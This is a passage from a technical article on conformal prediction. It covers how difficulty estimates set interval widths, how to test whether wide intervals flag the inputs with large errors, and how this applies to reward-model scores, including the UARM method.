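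Intervals that are narrower on average can even be worse for flagging. The constant-width intervals in the table are slightly narrower on average than those from the correct estimate, but they can't flag anything.

Calibration can correct the size of uncertainty estimates but not how they rank inputs. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) notes that uniform scaling can always correct the average size of the uncertainties, but that matching them to the errors at each level of uncertainty requires some positive correlation between the two already. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who works on conformal methods, writes in a comment on the blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* that these methods "inherit many properties of the base heuristic notion of uncertainty", and compares them to an insurance policy on top of it.

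### Intervals built in other ways

Conformalised quantile regression has no separate σ. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) introduced it in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. For 90% intervals, it works as follows.

1. Train a model to predict two quantiles of the label for each input: lo(x), with 5% of labels below it, and hi(x), with 5% above it. The loss for hi(x) charges 0.95 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.05 per point when it is too high, and the loss for lo(x) does the reverse.
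2. For each calibration example, compute E = max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)). This is the distance by which the label falls outside the raw interval, and it is negative if the label is inside.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these values, with the same k as before, and call it Q.
4. For a new input, report the interval from lo(x) − Q to hi(x) + Q.

The final width is the raw width plus 2Q. Q is the same for every input, so the widths stay in the same order as the raw widths. Q can be negative, as *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (2023) mentions, in which case the intervals shrink. Adding a constant changes the ratios between widths, unlike multiplying by a constant. With Q = 1, raw widths of 1 and 3 become 3 and 5. But the quantile model still determines which inputs are flagged, just as σ does elsewhere. Unlike with σ, changing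 the failure rate α can change the order, because a new α requires new quantiles.

Whether this method beats normalisation depends on how well the model estimates the quantiles. In a simulation with uneven noise and outliers, Romano and colleagues found that the method's intervals averaged 1.99 in length, compared with 2.86 for normalised intervals and 2.91 for constant ones, all with about 91% coverage.

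Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, found the opposite. The task was to predict the stress at which a steel fails after many load cycles, using 437 samples split at random 50 times. The raw quantile intervals covered only 76.5% of values. Calibration added an average of 21.8 megapascals (MPa) to each end and raised coverage to 92%, but the intervals were then 200 MPa wide on average, about twice as wide as the normalised ones.

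The order of these widths was also doubtful. The quantile intervals averaged 200 MPa wide for the quarter of steels with the lowest predicted strength, but 138 and 116 MPa for the middle two quarters. Constant-width intervals covered 97% to 98% of the steels in each of these three quarters, which suggests that the prediction errors were similar. A flag based on the quantile intervals would have picked many steels from the lowest quarter ahead of those in the middle two without good reason.

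Mondrian calibration can change the order of inputs from different groups, but inputs in the same group share a multiplier, so their order stays the same. *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) proves this for images, where the pixels of each view share a factor, and notes that ranking tests within single views can't detect that factor.

This can fix the poem estimate only if the groups are well chosen. If we group responses by σ, with poems in one group and everything else in the other, poems get a half-width of 1.64 and all other responses get 1.97. The false flags on poems disappear, but code now has the same half-width as ordinary responses, so the widths still can't distinguish it. Making code a separate group would give it a half-width of 4.93, but the developer would already have to suspect that code is difficult.

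Recalibrating a whole predicted distribution can also change the order. Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover only 80% of labels, so a developer reports its 97% intervals instead. An input whose predicted distribution has long tails then gains more width than one with short tails, and may end up with the wider interval. *Instant Uncertainty Calibration of NeRFs Using a Meta-Calibrator* (2023) illustrates such a reversal with two pixels of a computer-generated view.

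### Noise, ignorance and systematic error

To choose a good σ, it helps to know why a score might be wrong. Let μ(x) be the average rating that a response would get from a very large number of annotators. Imagine training the reward model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and let f̄(x) be its average score for the response. The expected squared difference between a new rating and the score from one training run is then

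s²(x) + v(x) + b²(x).

- s²(x) is label noise, the variance of individual ratings around μ(x).
- v(x) is the variance of the score from one training run to the next. It reflects the model's ignorance, and usually falls as training data accumulate.
- b(x) = f̄(x) − μ(x) is systematic error. It stays the same however often one retrains the model in the same way.

The literature often calls label noise aleatoric uncertainty and other error epistemic uncertainty. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) counts a badly specified model as a source of epistemic uncertainty, so the term there includes systematic error as well as variation between training runs. Many estimates of epistemic uncertainty measure only the variation between runs.

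The appropriate remedy depends on which of the three sources of error caused the flag. If half the annotators give a response 0 and the other half give it 4, a score of 2 is two points away from every rating, but no other score would have a smaller expected squared error, so a flag on that response reflects disagreement between annotators. If the flag is caused by ignorance, collecting more ratings of similar responses may help, while systematic error may require a different model or different training data. A bias shared by most annotators is already part of μ(x), so none of the three terms includes it.

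The main sources of σ are sensitive to different parts of this sum.

| Source of σ | Label noise | Ignorance | Systematic error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second model fitted to errors | yes | if its data include similar inputs | if held-out labels reveal it | extra labels or several more training runs |
| spread of an ensemble | no | yes | not if the members share it | training and running every member |
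| predicted variance | yes | poorly | only if it affects the training errors | a different training loss |
| distance to training examples | no | roughly | no | storing and searching the training set |

### A second model fitted to the errors

The most direct approach is to train a second model, g, to predict the absolute error |y − f(x)| from the input, and set σ(x) = g(x). This residual model can learn any pattern in the size of the errors that appears in its training data, whatever its cause.

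The errors used to train the residual model must come from examples that f was not trained on. A very flexible f has errors close to zero on its training examples, whether they are easy or hard, so the residual model would learn little about difficulty from them. Boruah warns that, without a remedy, the method in effect reverts to constant-width intervals.

The remedy in that experiment was cross-fitting, which splits the training set into five parts, trains the predictor on four of them, and records its errors on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every training example an "out-of-fold" error, and the residual model is trained on these errors. The calibration set isn't used in this step. The errors tend to be a little too large because each predictor is trained on only four-fifths of the data, but calibration corrects for this if the excess is roughly proportional. Boruah also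 set a floor under σ, at a tenth of the average training error, to avoid dividing by almost zero. The floor can create ties among the narrowest intervals, but it doesn't affect which ones are the widest.

On the steel data, the interval widths followed the errors fairly well. In the quarter with the highest predicted strength, the errors had a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa, about 2.7 times that in the other three quarters. The normalised intervals averaged 170 MPa wide there and 65 to 72 MPa elsewhere. Coverage in that quarter was 87%, up from 76% with constant-width intervals. The average signed error was −0.1 MPa, so the model didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate the strength of strong steels, although opposite biases within the quarter could have cancelled out.

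Cross-fitting takes little compute for a small regression model, but for a reward model with 70 billion parameters it requires five extra training runs. The alternative is to set aside labelled examples for the residual model, as Seedat, Jeffares and colleagues (2023) do in *Improving Adaptive Conformal Prediction Using Self-Supervised Learning*. They concede that when labels are scarce, reusing the training data may work better despite the risk of overfitting.

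Their contribution is to feed the residual model the error of another network, trained on a task whose answer is known even for new inputs, such as reconstructing the input itself. An input that is hard to reconstruct may also be hard to score. They found that adding this error as an input improved the estimates, particularly where data were sparse.

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 13 data sets, including normalisation by a residual model fitted to training errors. It scored intervals by their width plus a penalty for missed values, so lower is better. Compared with constant-width intervals, normalising lowered the score by 23% for house prices, but raised it by 23% for pupils' test results and by about 6% for concrete strength and red wine quality. Overfitted training errors are a plausible cause of the worse results,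 but the comparison didn't include a cross-fitted version that could confirm this.

A residual model can also break the coverage guarantee if it learns from the calibration set. *Efficient Normalized Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification for Anti-Cancer Drug Sensitivity Prediction* (Nolte, Ghosh and Pal, 2024) compared several estimates on 10,838 measurements of how cancer cells respond to drugs. Intervals based on a random forest fitted to the errors covered only 70% of values at a target of 90%. Nolte and colleagues attributed this to the forest's poor predictions and a lack of data, but a poor σ can't cause such a large shortfall on its own, because the guarantee holds even for a random σ. More likely, calibration data influenced the forest, which would make the calibration scores too small and q̂ too low.

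### The spread of an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of M predictors trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Their average f̂(x) serves as the score, and the difficulty estimate is the standard deviation of their answers:

σ(x) = √[ Σ (f_m(x) − f̂(x))² / (M − 1) ].

Training and running M large models takes a lot of compute. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less, since it needs only one trained network. It makes many predictions for the same input, each time switching off a random share of the network's units, and uses their spread.

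Neither method measures label noise. If annotators disagree about a response but the ensemble was trained on thousands like it, its members may all predict the same average rating. In Boruah's experiment, intervals taken directly from the range of a 100-model ensemble's predictions were only 46 MPa wide and covered 65% of values. Calibration would have widened them to cover 90%, but in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement, so inputs with noisy labels would still have ranked low.

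An error that all the members share is a more serious problem for flagging. Write each member's score as

f_m(x) = μ(x) + b(x) + u_m(x),

where b(x) is the shared error and u_m(x) is the member's own deviation. The average score contains b(x) in full. But when we subtract the average from each member's score, μ(x) and b(x) cancel, so the spread depends only on the u_m(x). It would be the same if b(x) were zero or ten points.

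Suppose five reward models have learned to overrate long answers. A long, empty answer should score 1, but they give it 3.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.07. A short answer should score 2.3, and the models give it 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, with an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.29. With q̂ = 3, the intervals are 3.5 ± 0.2 and 2.0 ± 0.9. The short answer gets the wider interval, although its average score is off by 0.3 points and the long answer's is off by 2.5.

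Calibration doesn't solve this problem. If such long answers make up only 5% of the data, 90% intervals can miss them all. If they are common enough to affect the quantile, q̂ has to rise to about 35 to cover them. The long answer's interval then becomes 3.5 ± 2.5 and the short answer's 2.0 ± 10. This restores coverage, but the short answer is still wrongly ranked as less reliable because its interval is wider.

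Ensemble members that share ratings, architecture and a pretrained base model can be expected to share errors, because varying the random seed does not correct a fault in the ratings or the base model. Experiments with ensembles of reward models are needed to measure how often this happens in practice.

A residual model could detect the same bias. If it is trained on held-out long answers with ratings near 1 and scores near 3.5, it will learn to predict an error of about 2.5 for long answers and give them wide intervals. This works only if its data include such answers, the annotators don't overrate them too, and its inputs contain enough information to distinguish them from good answers.

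If an error is visible in the ratings, the reward model would often have learned to avoid it. The bias is most likely to survive if the reward model was trained on other data, or if it is too simple to represent the pattern, as a linear probe might be. If the errors always go in the same direction, one could correct the score, which is a reason to consider predicting the signed error.

### A predicted variance

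A network can learn to predict its own error along with the label. In the usual version it has two outputs, a prediction m(x) and a variance z(x), and training minimises

(y − m(x))² / 2z(x) + ½ log z(x).

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the second one that is too large. For a group of inputs that all get the same variance, the best value is their average squared error. The difficulty estimate is σ(x) = √z(x), which takes almost no compute at prediction time.

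This estimate includes label noise, but it comes from errors on the training data, so it has the same overfitting problem as a residual model without cross-fitting. For an unfamiliar kind of input, the variance is an extrapolation and can be small without evidence to support it.

Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related measure in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*. They studied seven networks that reconstruct scenes from photographs and give each pixel a confidence *C*. Training minimises *C* × error − *a* log *C*, where *a* is a constant, so the best confidence for a group of pixels is *a* divided by their average error. One can therefore read *a*/*C* as the expected error.

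On 13 data sets, these expected errors were much better at ranking pixels by actual error than at predicting its size. Within an image, the median rank correlation between expected and actual error was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the expected errors were off by a median factor of 2.4, and nearly always too small. Deng and colleagues corrected the average size for each data set with two constants that did not change the ranking. This is encouraging for flags, since a method that flags the widest few per cent of intervals needs only the order. However, in half of the combinations of network, data set and output that they tested, the correlation was negative for more than 8% of the images, so in those images confidence tended to be higher for pixels with larger errors.

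Nolte and colleagues also got their best results from a predicted variance. They replaced the last layers of a neural network with a set of decision trees whose leaves each hold a mean and a variance. The table gives the correlation between σ and the actual error, and the results for 90% intervals.

| Difficulty estimate | Correlation with error | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| random forest fitted to the errors | 0.30 | 70% | 1.06 |
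| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.34 | 91% | 2.64 |
| variance from the trees | 0.38 | 92% | 1.81 |

The correlations are all modest, but even a perfect σ predicts only how large errors tend to be, not the size of a particular error. In the example with code and poems, the correct σ has a correlation of only 0.51 with the absolute error. Dropout's intervals are nearly 50% wider than the trees', but the gap between their correlations is comparatively small, so comparing widths would exaggerate how much better the trees are for flagging.

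### Distance to the training examples

A prediction is more trustworthy if the predictor has seen similar inputs. Papadopoulos and colleagues used this idea for nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a label from the k most similar training examples. In its simplest form the estimate is

σ(x) = γ + d(x)/d_med,

where d(x) is the total distance from x to its k nearest training examples, d_med is the median of this total over the training set, and γ is a constant that limits how much the widths vary. It needs no labels at all, but one has to store and search the training set and choose a distance that reflects real similarity.

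Distance from the training data measures unfamiliarity, which is only a rough guide to error. An answer in a rare language may be far from all the training data and still easy to score. A disputed answer to a common question may be hard to score despite having thousands of close neighbours. Distance also can't detect a bias that the model learned from plentiful data. To account for label noise, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a second measure, the spread of the neighbours' labels.

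Gaussian process regression, which predicts a label together with a variance, has a similar weakness. In its standard form, with its settings fixed, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not on their labels. Boruah's Gaussian process gave the strongest quarter of steels intervals only 1.2 to 1.4 times as wide as those for the other quarters, although the main model's errors varied 2.7 times as much there. The intervals covered 74% of values in that quarter.

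*Target Strangeness* (Bose, Ethier and Guinand, 2024) compares the prediction with the neighbours' labels. It estimates the distribution of those labels and sets σ to 1 minus its density at the predicted value. If a reward model gives 3.5 to an answer whose neighbours all have ratings near 1, the density is low and σ is high. The method can therefore expose some systematic errors that distance alone would miss, as long as the neighbours are comparable.

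They tested it on predictions of how much radio signals weaken on their way to a receiver. The intervals averaged 24.3 decibels wide, compared with 25.4 when σ was the spread of the neighbours' labels. But coverage was also slightly lower, at 89.2% against 89.9%, and they chose each method's settings to give the narrowest intervals. The difference is too small to show that either estimate is better, and we can't tell from the widths which one gives better flags.

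### Combined estimates

Since no single estimate covers every cause of error, some methods combine two. The simplest is to add them. In CLEAR, the method of Azizi and colleagues, the half-width is

γ₁ · (noise(x) + λ · spread(x)),

although the two sides of the interval can differ. The noise part comes from quantiles of the errors and the spread part from an ensemble. Calibration sets γ₁, which scales every interval equally. The weight λ is different, because it can change the order. Take one input with a noise of 1 and a spread of 0.1, and another with a noise of 0.4 and a spread of 0.3. The noisy input has the wider interval if λ is below 3, and the one with the larger spread does if λ is above 3.

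CLEAR tries more than 4,000 values of λ and keeps the one with the lowest quantile loss on held-out data, which favours narrow intervals that rarely miss the true value. In a study of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the selected λ was 0.64 when the model was given only two features of each house, and the spread part was about 3% as large as the noise part. With all the features but only a fifth of the training data, the selected λ was 100, the largest value tried, and the spread part was 250 times as large as the noise part. A flag based on width would have marked houses with noisy prices in the first case and houses on which the ensemble disagreed in the second.

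On 17 data sets, intervals based only on the ensemble's spread were on average 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, while those based only on the noise estimate were 3% wider, so most of the benefit on ordinary test data came from modelling the noise. The ensemble's spread should matter more for unfamiliar inputs, and in simulations it prevented low coverage far from the training data. If the ensemble's members share a bias, neither part would reveal it unless it appeared in the held-out errors. The main experiments used the same data to choose λ and to calibrate the intervals, which weakens the guarantee, so Azizi and colleagues also tested a version with separate data for each.

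EPICSCORE, the method of Cabezas and colleagues, splits the calibration set in two and uses one part to fit a Bayesian model of the whole distribution of the absolute error at each input. The model averages over many possible error distributions, so the distribution it predicts is wider where data are scarce. The other part of the calibration set determines a level t, and the half-width for a new input is the t-quantile of its predicted error distribution. The method needs a second model and leaves fewer examples for calibration. In the comparison on 13 data sets, the version based on a neural network with dropout was among the best methods on 12. On the pupils' test results, where the ordinary residual model had done 23% worse than constant-width intervals, this version did only 1% worse.

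With EPICSCORE, the order of the widths can depend on the failure rate α. Suppose the predicted absolute error is roughly normal, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for one input, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for another. At t = 0.5 the half-widths are 1.0 and 0.8, but at t = 0.9 they are 1.26 and 1.44, so the second input now has the wider interval. The developer therefore has to choose α before testing the flags, whereas with a single σ(x), changing α doesn't change which inputs have the widest intervals.

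## How can one test whether the flagged inputs are the ones with large errors?

To test a flag, a developer needs labelled examples that were not used to train the predictor, fit σ or calibrate the intervals. The developer can then compute the error on each example and check whether the flagged inputs have the large errors. Papers on conformal methods usually report coverage and average width instead, which do not test this.

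### Coverage and average width

Coverage is close to its target for any σ. Average width depends on σ, but a method can shorten its intervals without learning anything about difficulty. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two doctors who predict how long patients will take to recover. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice predicts zero to four years for everyone. Bob predicts zero to five years for a random three quarters of his patients and tells the rest that they will recover at once. Both are right for 60% of patients (for Bob, 0.75 × 80%), but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average 4. Bob does better on the usual metrics even though he chooses at random which patients get wide intervals.

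Min and colleagues show that Bob's trick is an extreme case of a normalised interval, in which σ is randomly either almost zero or a fixed positive number. In a simulation with 80% intervals, the trick cut the average length from 21.9 to 21.3 with no loss of coverage. A researcher can do a milder version of this by accident. A σ learned by a neural network differs from one training run to the next, so if a researcher trains it several times and reports the run with the shortest intervals, those intervals may be shorter only by chance.

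Average interval width does not show how coverage varies across inputs. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) points out that two sets of intervals often have similar average widths but very different local coverage.

### Measures that use the errors

The most direct test is to measure the flag's recall, which is the share of large errors it catches, and its precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that have large errors. This requires choosing in advance the tolerance above which an error counts as large and the review budget, which is the share of inputs that people have time to check. Both measures treat an error just above the tolerance the same as a disastrous one, and both can change if the tolerance or the budget does. Precision is also limited when the flag marks more inputs than have large errors. For example, if 3% of inputs have large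 errors and the flag marks 10%, precision can't exceed 30%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a tolerance but no budget. It is the probability that a random input with a large error has a wider interval than a random input without one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC averages over all budgets, it can be high even when the flag fails at the budget in use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs have large errors, and σ ranks 50 inputs without large errors first, then the 50 with them, then everything else. The AUROC is 900/950, or 0.95, but a flag on the widest 5% catches none of the large errors.

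One can also reject inputs in order of width, widest first, and plot the average error on those that remain. Chemists call this plot a confidence curve, and it should fall as one rejects more inputs. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) used such curves to test predictions of the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism. The curves fell for all three of a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty estimates. But the average can fall because many moderate errors have been removed while a few very large ones remain, and a more accurate predictor has a lower curve regardless of its σ.

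Rank correlation can be computed without choosing a tolerance or a budget. It ranks the inputs by width and by absolute error, then correlates the two rankings. This gives the order of the ordinary inputs as much weight as the order of the worst ones. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports that one σ, based on distance from the training data, had a rank correlation of −0.04 with the errors on a set of molecules. The very highest values of σ still went with larger errors, so a top-k flag might have worked even though the correlation was close to zero.

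Finally, one can sort the inputs into bins by interval width and compute the coverage in each. If coverage in the widest bin is well above the target, the intervals there are wider than the errors justify. With the poem estimate from the earlier example, 90% intervals cover 100% of the poems and 89% of everything else, which correctly suggests that the wide intervals are on the wrong inputs. But coverage is an average over each bin, so it can be close to the target even when σ puts low-noise and high-noise inputs in the same bin, as happened in the simulation by Dewolf and colleagues.

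Checking coverage within bins also takes a lot of data. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting that 95% intervals cover only 90% requires about 200 examples, and that detecting a difference of one percentage point requires over 2,000. If the bin of interest holds the widest 5% of intervals, getting 200 examples in it requires 4,000 labelled examples in total.

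*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) avoids bins by training a classifier to predict from the input whether the interval will contain the true value. If the classifier does better on held-out data than a constant prediction of 1 − α, coverage must be uneven. Apart from sampling noise, a weak classifier can only underestimate the unevenness. The test is good for finding inputs whose intervals are too narrow, but intervals can pass it without having useful widths, as constant-width intervals do when the noise level is the same for every input.

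These measures can disagree. In an image-classification test on the Caltech-101 data set, *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) replaced entropy, a standard uncertainty measure, with a new one. The AUROC for detecting mistakes rose from 0.73 to 0.89, but the correlation with the size of the loss fell from 0.68 to 0.50. For a flag that sends inputs to human reviewers, the main measure should probably be recall at the actual review budget, and the developer should choose the measure before seeing the results.

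### The best result that any σ can achieve

In the earlier example, errors have a standard deviation of 3 on the 10% of responses that contain code and 1 on the rest. If errors above 3 points count as large, 3.4% of all responses have one, and flagging exactly the responses with code catches 93% of them. But even though σ is exactly right for every input, 68% of the flags are false alarms, because a normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation only 32% of the time.

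The table compares this correct σ with two others. The shuffled σ assigns the same values to responses at random. The last column ranks responses by their actual errors, which requires the labels. Ties are in random order.

| Measure | Correct σ | Shuffled σ | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, widest 10% flagged | 93% | 10% | 100% |
| Precision, widest 10% flagged | 32% | 3% | 34% |
| Precision, widest 3.4% flagged | 32% | 3% | 100% |
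| AUROC for large errors | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Root-mean-square error after rejecting the widest 10% | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation with absolute error | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage in the widest 10% (target 90%) | 90% | 99% | 100% |

At a budget of 10%, most of the false alarms are unavoidable because there are fewer large errors than flags. At the smaller budget, flagging by the true errors would produce no false alarms, but flagging by the correct σ still has a precision of 32%, because nothing in the input shows which third of the code responses will have large errors.

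Even a perfect σ can have a low rank correlation with the size of the errors. Pernot explains that large errors should come mostly from inputs with a large σ, but small errors can come from any input. In a synthetic data set with a perfect σ, the rank correlation was 0.49, and it fell to about zero when the same σ values were paired with errors of constant spread. Rasmussen and colleagues got 0.55 with a perfect σ that varied widely, and 0.31 when the largest σ was only three times the smallest, which they consider more realistic for chemical data. They also found that researchers interpret such correlations inconsistently. One group took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as a sign that its estimate was useful, while another took 0.52 as a reason for caution.

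Simulation gives a better reference. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) keeps every σ, draws a random error for each input from a distribution with that standard deviation, and computes the confidence curve for these simulated errors. Repeating this many times gives the curve to expect if σ is right. Rasmussen and colleagues do the same for rank correlation. A conformal σ can be in any units, so the simulated errors need a scale. Multiplying each σ(x) by a normalised score drawn at random from the calibration set sets this scale and also avoids assuming a normal distribution.

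Rasmussen and colleagues applied their reference to a random forest that predicts how readily molecules dissolve in fat rather than water. With 150,000 training molecules, the rank correlation between σ and the error was 0.14, compared with a simulated value of 0.21. So σ ranked the errors less well than it should have, but it was still somewhat useful, since the bin with the highest σ had nearly twice the error of the bin with the lowest.

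Since the reference is computed from σ itself, a bad σ can meet it. If σ is almost constant, the expected correlation is close to zero and easy to achieve. A σ can even exceed its reference, as one distance-based σ did with a correlation of 0.23 against a simulated 0.13, because its values covered too narrow a range. Refitting the scale raised the reference to 0.24 without changing the order of the inputs. The simulation therefore checks whether the errors vary as much as σ implies, but seeing whether σ is useful still requires comparing its recall with that of other flags. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) likewise advises against using the correlation alone to compare or validate methods.

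*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a similar breakdown for classifiers that can decline to answer. It bounds the distance from a perfect ordering by a sum of terms for irreducible noise, the limits of the model, wrong ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as shifts in the data. A better σ for a fixed predictor can reduce only the ranking term. In the code example that term is already zero, and the remaining false alarms are due to noise.

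### Mixing several tasks

A test set that combines easy and hard tasks can make σ look better than it is. Suppose a reward model scores four translations and four essays. Two translations have a half-width of 0.4 and two have 0.6, and each pair has errors of 0.2 and 0.6. Two essays have a half-width of 1.4 and two have 1.6, and each pair has errors of 1.2 and 1.6. Within each task, the correlation between width and error is zero. Over all eight responses, the rank correlation is 0.80, but only because the essays have both wider intervals and larger errors than the translations.

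The choice of test inputs has the same effect. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a model on a cubic curve between −4 and 4. The rank correlation between σ and the error was 0.05 on test points from the same range, and 0.65 on test points between −6 and 6, a third of which lay outside the training range.

For AUROC, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates the two effects. The paper compares a language model's correct and incorrect answers, with several answers to each question. Every correct answer forms a pair with every incorrect one, and the pooled AUROC is

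(N_same · A_same + N_diff · A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff),

where N_same counts the pairs from the same question, A_same is the share of those pairs that the certainty measure orders correctly, and N_diff and A_diff are the same for pairs from different questions. On average, 99% of the pairs came from different questions. One certainty measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.80 but ordered only 58% of the same-question pairs correctly.

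*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which studies how to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will fail, gives an extreme example. A predictor based only on each task's difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Within tasks its AUROC was exactly 0.5, because it gave every attempt at a task the same score. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) adds that with only one attempt per problem there are no same-problem pairs, so the pooled figure measures only the ranking of problems. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can also reverse the order of two methods.

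A reviewer with a mixed pile of responses gains from checking the essays first, but a list of hard tasks would be enough for that. In reward model training, the comparison that matters is often between responses to the same prompt, as in group relative policy optimisation. A σ that depends only on the prompt can't show which of those responses has the less reliable score. Tests should therefore report results within prompts or tasks as well as pooled results, including tests of model judges that grade several kinds of work.

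### Controls

Even within a single task, a flag can pick out inputs with large errors for reasons that have little to do with the interval. The table lists comparisons that can reveal this. Each should use the same number of flags.

| Comparison | Result in favour of the flag | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| random flags | recall is clearly above the random range | recall is within that range |
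| σ shuffled within each task | recall drops sharply | recall barely changes, so σ only separates tasks |
| uncalibrated σ | calibration raises recall | recall is the same, so calibration adds nothing to the ranking |
| predicted score alone | width still finds large errors among similar scores | the score finds as many |
| length alone | width still finds large errors among responses of similar length | length finds as many |
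| another σ, same predictor | the flag catches more large errors | the other σ catches as many for less work |

Comparing a flag with random marking requires the range of random results as well as their average. If 34 of 1,000 responses have large errors and the flag marks 100, random marking would catch 3.4 of them on average, but it would catch seven or more about 5% of the time. Catching seven is therefore weak evidence that the flag works better than chance, even though it is about twice the random average. Test sets with few large errors often can't show whether a flag is better than random marking.

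If calibration multiplies every σ by the same number, a top-k flag must mark the same inputs before and after. If it doesn't, either the method does something more, such as calibrating each group separately, or the code has a bug. Rabanser and Papernot found that simple rescaling rarely changed the ranking in their experiments, whereas calibrators that used richer features of the input could improve it. If the flag marks the same inputs, the conformal step shouldn't be credited for the flag's success, but this isn't evidence against σ.

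The test should also control for the score itself, because the score limits how large the error can be. On a scale from 0 to 4, a score of 2 can be off by at most 2 points, while a score of 4 can be off by 4. If the tolerance is 2.5, one can rule out large errors for middling scores without any σ. Some difficulty estimates are also functions of the score alone, such as √(p(1−p)) for a probe that returns a probability p. To test whether σ identifies large errors better than the score alone does, a developer can group responses with similar scores and compute recall within the groups, or fit the average error at each score on separate data and use that as a baseline σ.

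Length can also mislead by affecting the correctness labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty measures on question answering, with seven ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. Length alone was competitive when correctness meant overlap with the wording of a reference answer, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. The overlap scores depended on length. Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty measure only pull AUROC towards 0.5, whereas mistakes correlated with the measure can make it look better or worse than it is.

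The same could happen with ratings. If annotators overrate long answers and the reward model does not, the model's measured errors on long answers will be large. A σ that grows with length would then seem to predict the model's errors, even though the annotators made the mistakes. Grouping answers by length would show that the measured errors depend on it, but only more careful ratings could show whether the original ratings or the model's scores were wrong.

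Comparisons between difficulty estimates have to keep the predictor fixed, since a more accurate predictor makes fewer large errors regardless of σ. This is easy to get wrong with ensembles, because the average score usually replaces the score of a single model. In *Locus*, a paper on flagging risky predictions, Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026) used the same random forest for all the methods on each of 13 data sets. They set the tolerance so that about 30% of errors exceeded it, and had each method accept about 70% of inputs. On house prices, selecting predictions by an estimate of the label's variance left large errors in 26.6% of those accepted. Selecting them by a score for unusual inputs left large errors in 34.8%, worse than the roughly 30% expected from accepting predictions at random.

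Counting the inputs that two estimates both flag also helps. If each flags 100 of 1,000 responses, about 10 will overlap by chance. When both flags have high recall and overlap heavily, they probably mark the same errors. If they overlap little but both have fairly good recall, they may respond to different causes, such as label noise and unfamiliar inputs, and combining them could help. Little overlap together with poor recall suggests that the flags depend mainly on the choice of σ, as they do for the code and poem estimates. Heavy overlap doesn't prove that the flags are good, since both estimates could be tracking length.

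The same count works for a single σ retrained with a new random seed. Min and colleagues recommend reporting how much the interval for the same input changes between runs. If most of the flagged responses also change between runs, a flag on any one response is weak evidence that its score has a large error, even when recall is above chance in every run.

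## Do wide intervals mark the errors of reward models?

In June 2026, Pan and colleagues measured the errors of reward model scores on the half of the data with the narrowest conformal intervals. With their method, uncertainty-aware reward modelling (UARM), these errors were much smaller than on a random half, and smaller than with 12 other methods. This is direct evidence that interval width can track the errors of reward models, but part of the gain may come from more accurate scores.

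### How UARM builds its intervals

UARM has no separate σ. Its reward model outputs K + 1 quantiles of the rating a response might get, at levels 0, 1/K, 2/K, ..., 1, and learns them with the same kind of loss as conformalised quantile regression. The median is the score. The quantiles divide the rating scale into K blocks, each of which should contain the rating with probability 1/K, so the blocks are narrow where ratings are likely. The rest of the method has four steps.

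1. For a given response and every m from 1 to K, find the narrowest run of m neighbouring blocks.
2. For each calibration example, find the smallest m whose run contains the actual rating. This number takes the place of the normalised score.
3. Sort these numbers and take the k-th smallest, with the same k as before. Call it m̂.
4. For a new response, report the narrowest run of m̂ blocks as the interval.

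Suppose K = 4 and the quantiles for a response are 1.0, 2.2, 2.8, 3.2 and 4.0, so its score is 2.8. The narrowest single block runs from 2.8 to 3.2, the narrowest pair from 2.2 to 3.2, and the narrowest run of three from 2.2 to 4.0. Covering a rating of 2.5 takes two blocks, and covering a rating of 3.5 takes three. If calibration gives m̂ = 3, the interval is 2.2 to 4.0.

Calibration sets only the number of blocks, which is the same for every response. The reward model sets the width of each block, so it largely determines which responses get wide intervals. Changing α can still change how responses rank by interval width, because an extra block widens some intervals more than others.

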